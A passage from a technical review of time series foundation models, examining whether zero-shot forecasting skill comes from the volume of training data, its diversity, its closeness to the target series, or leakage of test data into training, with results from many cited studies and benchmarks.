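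A model trained on generated series can also forecast better than a classical method from the same family as its generator. AutoARIMA fits a SARIMA model to each test series, and SarSim0's basic generator is also a SARIMA model. On GIFT-Eval, PatchTST trained on SarSim0 had a CRPS of 0.573, better than AutoARIMA's 0.912, and a network trained on pure SARIMA series also beat AutoARIMA. On the M-Series, AutoARIMA remained slightly ahead. The networks may have done better on GIFT-Eval because AutoARIMA must estimate everything from a single series, while a trained network has learned from a billion examples which continuations are likely.

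All of Chronos-2's training examples with several related series were synthetic. Its generator made them by linking single series at random, either at the same moment or with a delay. Ansari and colleagues then used the model to estimate river flow in 1,582 German catchments. The generator does not imitate river flow, and the model had never trained on it. They scored the estimates by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The median score was 0.15 when the model had only past flow and 0.68 when it also had rainfall and other weather data.

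Delayed effects occur in many settings besides German rivers, so this result supports the view that covering broad kinds of pattern helps a model generalise. But a group of specialised networks trained on these catchments scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched them only after further training on the same data.

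## Training data close to the target

The third explanation for zero-shot performance, after volume and diversity, is closeness to the target. A model may do well on an unfamiliar dataset because it trained on series that behave similarly, as the split results of TOTEM's two specialists suggested. Testing this requires a measure of how close two datasets are.

### Measuring closeness

The simplest measure of closeness compares labels. *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) grades a corpus on three levels, by whether it contains the same kind of measurement as the target (such as temperature), series from a similar physical process, or the test dataset itself. The five models tested on jet engine data had all been trained on temperature or pressure readings, but their developers documented no series from engines or similar machinery.

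Domain labels leave out the sampling rate, which matters because a network often receives a sequence of steps without their duration. An electricity meter read every hour gives a daily cycle of 24 steps, but one read every 15 minutes gives a cycle of 96. In this respect, hourly electricity use is closer to hourly traffic than to electricity use read every 15 minutes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Cross-Domain Pre-Training Truly Help Time-Series Foundation Models?*, found that differences in sampling rate and in how series evolve can make pretraining on extra domains harmful. The effects were hard to guess from the labels, since unrelated domains sometimes brought large gains and related ones sometimes made forecasts worse.

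Ehrig and colleagues measured closeness from statistical features instead. A program computes each feature for every series and standardises it. It then takes the absolute difference for every pair of a source series *i* and a target series *j*. The median over all pairs gives a distance for each feature *p*, and the median over the features gives the distance between source *s* and target *t*:

$$d(s,t) = \underset{p}{\text{median}}\;\underset{i,j}{\text{median}}\;\left|f_{ip} - g_{jp}\right|$$

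Here *f* stands for the source's features and *g* for the target's. Ehrig and colleagues also compared shapes with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one curve in time to fit another as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences.

The diversity of a data source can be measured without reference to a target. For example, suppose the correlation of each reading with the one before it is 0.9 for every series in source A, while in source B the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Source B is more diverse on this feature, whatever the target.

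| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity (variance of the feature) | 0 | 0.083 |
| Median distance to a target at 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Median distance to a target at 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Share of series within 0.1 of the target at 0.9 | 100% | 20% |
| Share of series within 0.1 of the target at 0.2 | 0% | 20% |

Source A suits one target perfectly and the other not at all. Source B has a large median distance from both targets but contains some series close to each. The median distance can therefore understate how well a broad corpus covers a target.

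### Five sources and five targets

Ehrig and colleagues used these measures in 2024 to find out what predicts transfer to new data. They trained a recurrent network called DeepAR on each of five public datasets, then on all five pooled. The sources are Walmart sales (M5), mixed series from the M4 competition, electricity use, cash withdrawals (NN5) and exchange rates. The targets are solar power, road traffic, visits to Wikipedia pages and the sales of two wholesalers. All the series are weekly, which rules out differences in sampling rate, and each forecast covers 15 weeks.

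The errors below are root mean squared errors divided by the error of a naive forecast on the history. The diversity score is the sum of the variances of 24 features (the catch22 set plus the mean and standard deviation), after rescaling each variance to run from 0 to 1 across the sources.

| Training data | Time points | Diversity | Solar | Traffic | Wikipedia | Wholesaler 1 | Wholesaler 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
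| M5 | 6,677,310 | 8.25 | 1.45 | 4.46 | 1.42 | 2.93 | 1.09 |
| M4 | 718,000 | 12.86 | 0.71 | 1.97 | 1.23 | 3.49 | 0.77 |
| Electricity | 32,742 | 6.08 | 1.02 | 7.72 | 1.66 | 5.93 | 1.31 |
| NN5 | 9,990 | 5.15 | 0.77 | 3.20 | 1.29 | 4.36 | 1.25 |
| Exchange rates | 7,968 | 6.34 | 0.71 | 1.97 | 1.38 | 4.53 | 1.08 |
| All five pooled | 7,446,010 | 8.95 | 0.75 | 3.40 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| The target's own history | varies | | 0.85 | 3.04 | 1.05 | 1.74 | 1.19 |

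For each target, Ehrig and colleagues fitted straight lines relating the zero-shot results to the sources' diversity or their closeness to the target. Greater catch22 diversity was associated with more accurate forecasts and better uncertainty ranges on all five targets, but of these ten slopes, only the one for accuracy on Wholesaler 2 was statistically significant.

No measure of closeness consistently predicted accuracy. Sources closer to the target in a second set of ten features, from the tsfresh library, gave forecasts with less bias (the tendency to forecast too high or too low) on all five targets, though no slope was significant. Sources with more varied tsfresh features gave more biased forecasts for both wholesalers, and both slopes were significant. The published slopes for the other three targets repeat figures from the uncertainty results, apparently by mistake.

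The individual scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that closer training data gives lower error. M4 and exchange rates were the two sources furthest from every target by catch22 distance, yet they tied for the lowest error on solar power and traffic. Electricity was the closest source to traffic but had by far the highest error on it. These results may reflect flaws in the distance measure. Ehrig and colleagues standardised the features separately for sources and targets, which removes any average difference between the two groups. A median over features can also miss a large mismatch in a few important ones.

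Volume doesn't explain the results any better. M5 has 838 times as many time points as the exchange rate data, which has only eight series, but the model trained on M5 had about twice the error of the exchange rate model on solar power and traffic. The M5 model did better on Wholesaler 1, which Ehrig and colleagues attribute to the similarity between retail and wholesale sales.

Pooling all five sources gave the clearest benefit. M5 supplies 90% of the pooled time points, so adding the other four sources to it increased the volume by only 12%, yet the error fell by 16% to 72% on every target. The pooled model also beat all five single-source models on Wikipedia and Wholesaler 1, so access to the best single source cannot account for the whole gain. This evidence is limited, as it comes from one network design and five targets, but it favours breadth over both volume and closeness to the target.

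### Familiar and unfamiliar fields

In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) report that a model's zero-shot skill is tied to the domains it trained on. They tested three pretrained models on four synthetic datasets and one real one. Two of the synthetic datasets, D1 and D2, combine sine waves whose cycles fit together in a simple repeating pattern, a kind of pattern they consider typical of pretraining data. The other two, D3 and D4, combine randomly chosen sine waves whose cycles do not fit together, so the history shows only part of the overall pattern. The real dataset records one home's daily electricity use in 2023 and 2024.

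The table gives the MAE for forecasts of 128 steps. The models received 512 past readings for the synthetic series and 128 for the home.

| Test data | TimeGPT | TiRex | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| D2 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| D3 | 1.86 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| D4 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Home electricity | 6.91 | 3.78 | 4.63 |

These results fit the conclusion but do not establish it. MAE depends on the units, so the errors for the home and the sine waves are not comparable, and Karaouli and colleagues give no naive forecast to show how predictable the home is. The home could be hard for any model to forecast, whatever its training data, because a household has irregular habits, while D1 and D2 repeat exactly. To settle the question, they would have had to train the same model on different corpora.

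SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, was also trained on the home's own history. Its MAE was 4.28, compared with 4.49 for TimesFM, which has over 500 million parameters and was further trained on the same data. But TiRex, a generalist model with no training on the home, had an MAE of 3.78 with the same input length and horizon. If the test periods were the same, TiRex gave the best forecast.

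Comparing models with different corpora on the same series is more informative, because the difficulty of the series then affects them all. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, did this with six pretrained models and seven other methods, using readings from January 2026 onwards. The next table shows how much lower the best pretrained model's MASE was than that of the best classical method:

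| Test series | Reduction in MASE |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia visits, weekly | 28.4% |
| Wikipedia visits, daily | 25.8% |
| Wikipedia visits, monthly | 16.9% |
| Air quality, hourly | 12.6% |
| Weather, hourly | 12.5% |
| Danish electricity, hourly | −10.6% |
| Exchange rates, daily | No significant difference |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi point to TimesFM's training corpus to account for this order, which neither the strength of the seasonal cycle nor the irregularity of the series explained. TimesFM's developers describe the corpus as mostly Wikipedia page views, which supply around 100 billion time points. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series, the TimesFM models placed an average of 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places ahead on the others.

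This is some of the best available evidence that training data close to the target helps, but the effect is small. On daily visits, TimesFM 2.5 had a 5% lower MASE than Chronos-2, and on monthly visits the two were level. Chronos-2 beat the best classical method by 21% on daily visits, so most of the gain over classical methods does not depend on TimesFM's corpus. It could still depend on close training data if Chronos-2 was also trained on similar series.

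The electricity result shows that training data can share a domain label with the target without closely resembling it. Much of Moirai 2.0's training data came from the LOTSA archive, which is rich in energy series, yet the model's error (MASE) on Danish electricity was 13% higher than that of the classical Theta method. Most of the archive's energy readings come from individual buildings, while the Danish series describe a national grid. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 46 test series.

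In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) forecast daily stock returns with published models used zero-shot, with the same models trained further on financial data, and with models from the same families trained from scratch on financial data alone. They judged the forecasts partly by the Sharpe ratio before trading costs, which is a portfolio's average return divided by its volatility.

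With 512 days of history, the large zero-shot Chronos model had a Sharpe ratio of 2.92 on US stocks. A small Chronos model trained from scratch on financial data reached 5.42, closer to the 6.39 of CatBoost, a conventional decision-tree method. Further training the large model on financial data did not help, and its best Sharpe ratio was 0.07. The type of training data mattered here, and model size cannot explain the gain because the better model was smaller.

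The volume and variety of training data also mattered. Rahimikia and colleagues extended a TimesFM model's training data from US returns to global returns and company characteristics, which raised its Sharpe ratio by 4.00, to 7.62. Adding synthetic series instead improved the ratio by a similar amount, so the gain did not depend entirely on the extra data being financial. *FinCast* (2025) also supports specialised training. Its finance model had an average MSE 20% lower than that of existing general models on 3,632 held-out financial series, although the models differ in design as well as data.

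### Models trained on text, sound and images

If training data close to the target helps, a model trained on time series should forecast better than one trained on other kinds of data. *Zero Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested this on nine datasets outside the models' training data. It compared four time series models (Chronos, TimesFM, TimeGPT and MOMENT) with models for text (GPT), audio (Whisper) and images (ViT). Simple adapters converted each series into input the other models could accept, and turned their output into a forecast, without retraining the models.

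The time series models did best on most of the nine datasets, though GPT was competitive and beat them in some cases. The overall result favours training on the right type of data, since GPT usually did worse despite its very large and varied corpus. But the other models may have been at a disadvantage because they needed adapters to convert the data, while the time series models did not.

*VisionTS* (2024) suggests that the conversion matters a great deal. The model was trained only to fill in hidden parts of images, yet it forecast time series without further training. It ranked first by MASE in its developers' comparison with six published time series models on GIFT-Eval. The model may have learned some regularities that images share with time series, such as repeated textures and gradual changes in brightness. If so, data from another medium could contain patterns similar to the target's,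 and domain labels would not reveal the similarity.

### The target's own history

The closest training data to the target is the target's own past. Every zero-shot model receives some of it as input, and that part alone can support a good forecast. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) fitted a small autoregressive model to only the 512 readings that the zero-shot models received. The small model came close to their accuracy for forecasts of 96 and 192 steps. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) found that repeating the last seasonal cycle beat every pretrained model on data from four Huawei data centres.

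Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how much history a classical method needs to catch up with a generalist. They tested six pretrained models from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families against four cheap methods. These were a seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each of 30 datasets, they trained the cheap methods on the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training history. The break-even point is the smallest training size at which a classical method matches the best zero-shot model:

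$$n^* = \min\{\,n : \text{Error}_{\text{classical}}(n) \le \text{Error}_{\text{generalist}}\,\}$$

| Result | Datasets | Example | Generalist's MASE | Best classical MASE, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist ahead at every size | 16 | Pedestrian counts | 0.381 | 1.291 |
| Classical method ahead with 5% or less | 6 | Weather | 1.061 | 0.963 |
| Classical method first ahead with 20% or more | 8 | M3 monthly series | 2.061 | 0.602 |

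The generalist regained the lead on two of the eight datasets in the last row, M4 Daily and sunspots, once the classical methods had the full history. The generalists therefore beat fully trained classical methods on 18 of the 30 datasets.

On four of the eight late datasets, classical methods won at the first size Jerome and Simon could test, which was 24 to 29 readings. The rules of the experiment excluded shorter histories, so a break-even at 20% or 50% can mean about two years of monthly data. On three of the six early datasets, the best classical method was the seasonal naive forecast, which learns nothing from training.

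Jerome and Simon fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA to at most the latest 200 readings, even when a series was much longer. The pedestrian counts had over 13,000 training readings, and only XGBoost could learn from all of them. A stronger local model might have caught up with the generalists. Chronos-Bolt, one of the generalists, also had an advantage on M4 because it had trained on that dataset.

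Jerome and Simon found that a generalist is the safer choice when a series has fewer than 700 training readings and at least some seasonality, and less than 20% of that history is available. Outside this case, series length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation did not predict the result. A classifier using these features was right for 40% of datasets, while always guessing that the generalist would win would have been right for 53%. These features describe only the target. Its distance from the pretraining corpus might have predicted more, but the study did not measure it.

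Soni, Guduguntla and Das (2026), in *The Complexity Router*, had more success within one dataset. Their program examines each series and sends it either to a foundation model or to a small specialist trained on that dataset. It uses four features: trend strength, the standard deviation divided by the mean, the correlation between readings one seasonal cycle apart, and spectral entropy. The last is

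$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of the series' variation at frequency *k*. A pure sine wave has an entropy of zero, and irregular series have higher values.

Their main test used M4 Daily, which contains 4,227 series. Chronos was only slightly more accurate than DLinear, a linear specialist, and won on 50.3% of the held-out series. It tended to win when spectral entropy, relative variability or the seven-day correlation was high. Trend strength gave no usable rule. The router sent a series to Chronos if it met any one of the conditions:

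| Method | Share of series sent to Chronos | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Always DLinear | 0% | 1.233 |
| Always Chronos | 100% | 1.206 |
| Router | 31.6% | 1.179 |
| Best choice made in hindsight | 50.3% | 1.059 |

Chronos won on 61% of the series sent to it and on 45% of the rest. The router therefore detects a real difference between series but misses most of the possible gain. Computing the features takes about as long as seven DLinear forecasts, so the router saves computation only if a Chronos forecast requires more than about 11 times as much computation as a DLinear one.

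The two studies' findings conflict on which series suit a generalist. Jerome and Simon's early break-even datasets were mostly smooth and slow-moving, but the router favours Chronos when the correlation across seven days is at least 0.994. A value that high probably indicates a slow-moving series rather than a strong weekly cycle. The results also conflict on ETTh1, where the generalist won at every training size in Jerome and Simon's test but two neural specialists beat both foundation models in the test by Soni and colleagues. The outcome can evidently depend on how strong the local model is, so a generalist's win does not show that its corpus contained better information than the target's history.

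Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, tested whether a large volume of data from another field can replace local data. They trained several networks on 1.58 billion retail series plus synthetic series, and tested them on 15 competition datasets. Statistical methods fitted to each test series had the lowest error on 11 of the 15. The networks did worse without the synthetic series, which improved one network's CRPS by 7%. Despite its size, the retail corpus therefore lacked patterns that a simple generator could supply.

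### Separating breadth from closeness

A broader corpus is more likely to contain something close to any given target. Suppose each new source has a probability *q* of resembling the target, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *N* sources does is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If each source independently has a probability *q* = 0.05 of being close to the target, the probability that at least one is close is 40% for 10 sources and 92% for 50. Forecasts would therefore improve as the number of sources grew, even if the model benefited only from the close ones. In an experiment that varied only the number of sources, this improvement would look like an effect of diversity.

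How much this explanation can account for depends on how many ways series can differ. If series spread evenly through a space of *k* independent features, the typical distance from a target to the nearest of *M* training series shrinks in proportion to *M*^(−1/*k*). Halving that distance takes four times as many series with two features and about 4 million times as many with 22. Real features overlap, which reduces the number of series needed to cover the space. In Ehrig and colleagues' data, two combined dimensions captured 79% of the variation in the tsfresh features and 49% in the catch22 features.

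Breadth could also help in a way that does not depend on close examples. A network that trains on many kinds of series may learn general procedures, such as estimating a cycle from the history and continuing it, that work on patterns it has never processed. Four corpora with the same number of time points would separate the two explanations:

| | Contains series close to the target | Contains none |
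|---|---|---|
| Many sources | Broad and close | Broad and distant |
| One source | Narrow and close | Narrow and distant |

The broad, distant corpus should do better than the narrow, distant one if breadth has its own effect, and no better if only closeness matters. Comparing the two close corpora would show whether breadth still helps once suitable data is present, or whether it dilutes that data.

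The procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose a distance measure and a threshold before training any model, and apply them to individual series instead of dataset averages.
2. Remove every series within the threshold from the broad corpus, and replace it with the same number of time points from more distant series already represented there.
3. Build a control corpus by replacing the same amount of data at random, to check that the replacement itself does no harm.
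4. Train the same network from scratch on each corpus several times, with the same training budget, and repeat the test for many targets.

Choosing how to measure closeness is the hardest part, because catch22 and tsfresh gave different results for which sources were close to the target. Simulated systems would help, because an experimenter can generate them at chosen distances from the target.

Some experiments already have parts of this design. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) compares real and synthetic corpora of equal size and also pretrains on the target benchmark's own data. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) comes closer by training models of the same size, with the same budget, on two corpora of ten sources each. The "depth" corpus adds sources from five disciplines already present,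 and the "breadth" corpus has a different selection. Because the number of sources is equal, a difference between the models must come from which sources they trained on. Attributing it to breadth would still require checking that neither corpus was closer to the test systems.

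## Whether the test data had already been seen

Leakage, the overlap between training and test data, can look like a benefit of diversity, because a larger and broader corpus is more likely to contain the test set. Suppose a benchmark uses 23 of 401 public datasets, and two developers choose their training datasets at random from the same 401. If one chooses 20 datasets and the other 130, the first corpus would contain about one of the benchmark's datasets on average, and the second seven or eight. If the model trained on the larger corpus forecasts better, its developer may credit diversity for a gain that came from training on the test data.

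The figure of 401 comes from an audit by Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. They traced the datasets behind 22 published models and recorded whether each model's developers had used them for training or testing. Only 6% of the datasets, about 24, had never been used to train any of the models.

### Copies, shared sources and series that move together

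The simplest form of leakage is a training corpus that contains the test series. Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the Chronos and TimesFM papers use as a zero-shot test, so it cannot fairly rank the four models. Such overlaps are easy to miss. The archive that holds this dataset also contains part of it under another name, with every value divided by 1,000. The rescaling makes no difference to a model that normalises its input. Shared names can also suggest an overlap where there is none. Two collections include a car-ride dataset with the same name and cited source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips.

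A training corpus can also contain the test data at a different sampling rate. Chronos was trained on solar power data from every US state, at 5-minute and hourly intervals. The GIFT-Eval benchmark tests models on solar power in Alabama, at intervals from 10 minutes to a week. If both datasets come from the same records, averaging pairs of 5-minute readings produces the 10-minute test series. Some developers treat the same series sampled at different rates as independent data, but Meyer and colleagues argue that it should count as overlap. The developers of TiRex and Toto left the solar data out of training as a precaution.

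The third form can arise whenever series move together over the same period, even if they have no common source. A model trained on Germany's DAX share index through the crash of early 2020 has information about how the American S&P 500 behaved in the same weeks. Meyer and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer on each of two corpora of 484 series. Both corpora included seven share indices but not the S&P 500. The indices stopped at the end of 2019 in one corpus and ran through 2020 in the other.

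Until the beginning of May 2020, the mean absolute error on the S&P 500 was 190 points for the model trained on the later data and 217 for the other, a difference of about 12%. The model trained on the later data did better in eight of ten training runs. For the rest of the year, the two models performed about equally well. Meyer and colleagues tuned the network separately for each corpus and run, so different settings may explain some of the gap.

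They also describe a stronger case from Madrid, where Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast metro ridership with a model trained on bus, road and train ridership. The error was 439 when the training series stopped before the test period and 248 when they continued through it. Nearly all the training series there were closely related to the metro, whereas the share indices supplied under 1% of the leaking corpus's readings for the test year.

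### Benchmarks built to keep test data out

In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent overlap by publishing a benchmark and a training corpus together. The benchmark has 23 datasets with 144,000 series and 177 million time points. The corpus, GIFT-Eval Pretrain, has 88 datasets that are not in the benchmark. The first 90% of each benchmark dataset is for training specialised networks, and the last 10% is for testing.

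A model trained only on GIFT-Eval Pretrain is tested zero-shot. Adding the first 90% of the benchmark datasets to training, as Moirai 2.0's developers did, makes the test in-domain, even though the test readings stay out of training. The corpus also prevents leakage only if developers use it, and Aksu and colleagues note that TimesFM, Chronos and the original Moirai had all trained on some of the benchmark's data. Because the split is by dataset and not by date, a training series can still be correlated with a test series.

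To estimate the effect of the overlap, Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai on GIFT-Eval Pretrain and compared it with the original. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, the original's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 4 percentage points for the small model, 13 for the base model and 34 for the large one. These averages are unreliable because six pairs of scores in their table appear under two different datasets, apparently by mistake. Leaving out one of the two datasets gives about 4, 15 and 22 points, so larger models still gain more from the overlap. But GIFT-Eval Pretrain is a subset of the archive used to train the original, so retraining removed some variety along with the leaked data, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

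Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, instead looked for test data that earlier benchmarks had never or rarely used. Their benchmark, TIME, has 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks. The data come from government portals, companies and universities, open repositories and forecasting competitions. They argue that leakage is harder to spot in time series than in text, because a column of numbers has no meaning that a reader would recognise.

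Data that is new to benchmarks is not necessarily recent. TIME includes a British online shop's sales from 2009 to 2011, American commodity production from the early and middle 20th century, and electricity prices from an open benchmark published in 2021. Any of these could be in a large training corpus. Other datasets are less likely to have been seen, such as the occupancy of Singapore car parks from January to June 2025.

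Qiao and colleagues tested 12 models and found that newer versions of TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos consistently beat older ones. They conclude that recent progress is real and not just a better fit to familiar benchmarks. This is reasonable, but the newer models may also have trained on more recent data, which is more likely to include series that move together with the test data.

### The generic transformer with and without the overlap

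The best worked case of separating leakage from diversity is in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, the study that matched specialised designs with a plain transformer. Wen and colleagues trained the same network on different mixes of three ingredients:

- Real data from GIFT-Eval Pretrain, which they count as 132 datasets with 4.5 million series. The higher number of datasets probably comes from counting each sampling rate separately.
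- Ten million synthetic series from KernelSynth, the Gaussian process generator.
- Blends of real series made with TSMixup. A clean set has 4 million blends. A leaky set has 10 million, including some made from datasets that appear in 23 of GIFT-Eval's 97 test cases.

Every model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 2,048 windows, or about 205 million windows in total. The scores are relative to a seasonal naive forecast:

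| Training data | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSynth only | 0.832 | 0.584 |
| Real data only | 0.790 | 0.542 |
| Real data, KernelSynth and clean blends | 0.712 | 0.483 |
| Real data, KernelSynth and leaky blends | 0.696 | 0.480 |

Adding KernelSynth and the clean blends to the real data lowered MASE by 10% and CRPS by 11%. Neither longer training nor known leakage can explain this, as Wen and colleagues had removed the overlaps with the test cases. The result supports using a wider mix of data, although it doesn't show how much of the gain came from KernelSynth and how much from the blends. It also doesn't show how well a model can do with real data alone, and FlowState performed well after training only on GIFT-Eval Pretrain.

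Replacing the clean blends with the leaky ones lowered MASE by a further 2.2% and CRPS by 0.6%. Much of this apparent gain from diversity came from test cases whose datasets had contributed to the training data. When Wen and colleagues left out those 23 cases, the gap narrowed on the remaining 74, and the clean model did slightly better on CRPS.

The effect on those cases could be considerable. Both totals are geometric means, so if the two models had tied on MASE in the 74 clean cases, the leaky model's error in the other 23 would have to be about 9% lower than the other model's to produce the overall gap. The gap narrowed on the clean cases but did not disappear, so the actual difference is probably somewhat smaller. Some of it may come from general familiarity with those datasets rather than memorised test readings.

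The model with the broader mix still led on the TIME benchmark, where neither model had trained on any of the test cases. Its MASE was 0.660 against 0.669, and its CRPS was 0.549 against 0.556. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two models' scores is 0.975 to 0.995 on MASE and 0.977 to 0.997 on CRPS, so the lead is probably not due to chance in the choice of test cases.

Chance in training might explain the lead on TIME. Wen and colleagues trained each model only once, so their intervals do not cover differences between training runs. In a separate experiment, they repeated the clean recipe on other hardware and got a MASE of 0.719 on GIFT-Eval instead of 0.712. That 1% difference is nearly as large as the lead on TIME.

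Even if the lead is real, its cause is uncertain. Wen and colleagues caution that volume, composition and exposure to the test domains all vary together in these comparisons. The leaky set has 2.5 times as many blends, made from a wider range of sources, some of which may resemble the series in TIME. Training on 4 million blends from this wider range would have removed the difference in volume.

The difference in volume may matter less than it seems. The training program uses a form of stratified sampling, so it draws from most datasets with equal probability, whatever their size. If all the blends count as one dataset, 10 million of them get no more training time than 4 million. The main difference between the two models would then be which series went into the blends.

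### How many exposures it takes

The leaky set contained blends of series from the test datasets rather than plain copies, and training on a blend may or may not help a model forecast the original series. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested this with daily rainfall records. They chose 180 windows of 576 days and planted each in a training set as an exact copy, a near-duplicate with a correlation of 0.99, or a blend in which the window had a weight of 30% to 70%. They continued training six released models on this set and compared each model's improvement on the planted windows with its improvement on 400 windows it had not trained on.

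The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which a planted form had a detectable effect, out of a maximum of 320:

| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0 and 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | None | None | None |

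When Yang and colleagues scored the larger Chronos model after every pass through the data, exact copies had an effect from 8 exposures. TimesFM was the only family that benefited consistently from near-duplicates and blends. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because its training loss scores forecast values directly. The generic transformer's loss does too, so the model might respond similarly to blends, but nobody has tested this.

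Ordinary pretraining gives far fewer exposures. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of a rainfall record appears in only about 1.2 unblended training windows during Chronos's pretraining. Their planted copies also made up 19% of the training set and came at the end of training, which should make them easier to memorise. A single copy in a large corpus may therefore have little effect on Chronos. The difference in exposures is probably smaller for models that make several passes through their data, as TimesFM does.

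Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect in the released Chronos models. The Chronos corpus includes one network of American rain gauges but not neighbouring gauges that report to the same archive. The researchers matched 299 test windows to the released training files value by value, and compared Chronos's loss on them with its loss on windows from the neighbouring gauges over the same years. The loss was about 3% higher on the gauges that Chronos had trained on. Five models from other families, whose published corpora do not list these gauges, also had higher loss on them, so the difference comes from the rainfall itself.

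After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues found that their data were consistent with an advantage from leakage of at most about 5% of the loss, or just under 6% if nearby gauges count as one group. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more. It also covers only one variable and one family of models, and provides little evidence about regular series such as electricity demand.

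These small effects are compatible with the larger ones from retraining Moirai. In the retraining comparison, the small Moirai model gained little from overlap and the large one gained most. Yang and colleagues found no effect from planted copies in the small model, and they have no result for the large one because they could not train it stably.

### Tests on newly collected data

New data seems to avoid the problem. In September 2026, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six models on two recently collected series. One is a count of vehicles at a road junction in Iasi, Romania, with 7,478 readings taken every second. The other is the hourly electricity load of Poland's national grid over 17 months in 2024 and 2025. The table compares one of the most accurate models, Chronos-2, with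 ARIMA by symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

| Forecast | Chronos-2 | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 10 seconds ahead | 17% | 22% |
| Traffic, 30 minutes ahead | 28% | Over 65% |
| Electricity, 12 hours ahead | 3.9% | 14% |
| Electricity, 28 days ahead | 6.4% | 19% |

Leaked copies of the test data are unlikely to explain results this good on both series. But the baselines were weak. Michael and colleagues did not include a seasonal naive forecast, an obvious baseline for electricity data with a strong daily cycle. On Danish electricity readings from 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi had found that the best pretrained model performed worse than the best classical method.

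The range forecasts for traffic were much less reliable for some models. At the 30-minute horizon, intervals meant to contain 80% of the readings contained about 7% for TimesFM and 24% for Moirai 2.0, while Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed close to 80%. The exact figures are very uncertain because the traffic record is short and only two test windows fit at this horizon.

This test can show that zero-shot forecasting works on new data, but not whether volume or diversity made it work, because it uses one series per field and does not compare training corpora. It also does not fully rule out training on series that move together with the test series, since Chronos-2 came out in October 2025 and could have been trained on other European series from 2024. Meyer and colleagues propose a stricter rule that every test reading must be later than all the training data of every model compared.

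Even that rule has a drawback, because new data can differ from old data for reasons unrelated to leakage. Yang and colleagues also tested Chronos on rainfall from June 2024 onwards, after its developers had built the models. The loss was about 8% lower than on older records from the same group of gauges, none of which were in the corpus. Simple statistics of the rainfall, computed without any model, were different enough to distinguish the two periods. A comparison between leaked old data and clean new data would have suggested that leakage makes forecasts worse.

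### Which results leakage could explain

Comparisons of released models on public benchmarks are the most exposed. The models have different corpora, many of the test sets have been public for years, and the developers of the largest corpora do not always publish a full list of what is in them. Meyer and colleagues describe a benchmark in which three test datasets had been in some models' training data. The gap between those models and their best rivals was 47% to 184% on the three datasets, against at most 14% on the others. (The higher figure must be relative to the lower error, since no error can fall by more than 100%.)

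Experiments that add new real sources to a corpus may also add test data, unless the experimenter checks every addition for overlap. Overlap can also distort scaling curves. If the full corpus contains a copy of a test series, a random tenth of the corpus probably does not, so the test error would fall as the corpus grows even if the rest of the extra data were useless.

In resampling experiments, every model draws on the same raw data, but the sampling rule changes how often a model trains on a leaked series. In the earlier stadium sensor example, a million draws gave each of the sensor's windows about 37 exposures under balanced sampling and one under naive sampling. Yang and colleagues' thresholds for exact copies in Chronos and TimesFM lie between those two numbers. A test set that overlaps with a rare pattern in the corpus could therefore make balanced sampling look better than it is.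 Wang and colleagues avoided copies in their accuracy law experiment by testing the reweighted models on newly generated series.

TOTEM's comparison is easy to check because Talukder and colleagues trained every model from scratch on a short list of named datasets that excludes the test sets.

None of the three forms of leakage can affect models trained only on generated series when the test series are real, because their training corpora contain no measurements. However, a designer could still have tuned the generator to the benchmark.

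The fixed-volume experiments on chaotic systems also avoid copied test series and shared historical events. Their remaining weakness is that Panda's training and test systems share parents, so a training set with more systems is more likely to include a close relative of any given test system. Holding out both parents of every test system would remove this overlap and leave the number of training systems as the main difference between the models.

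## The same question for images, language and robots

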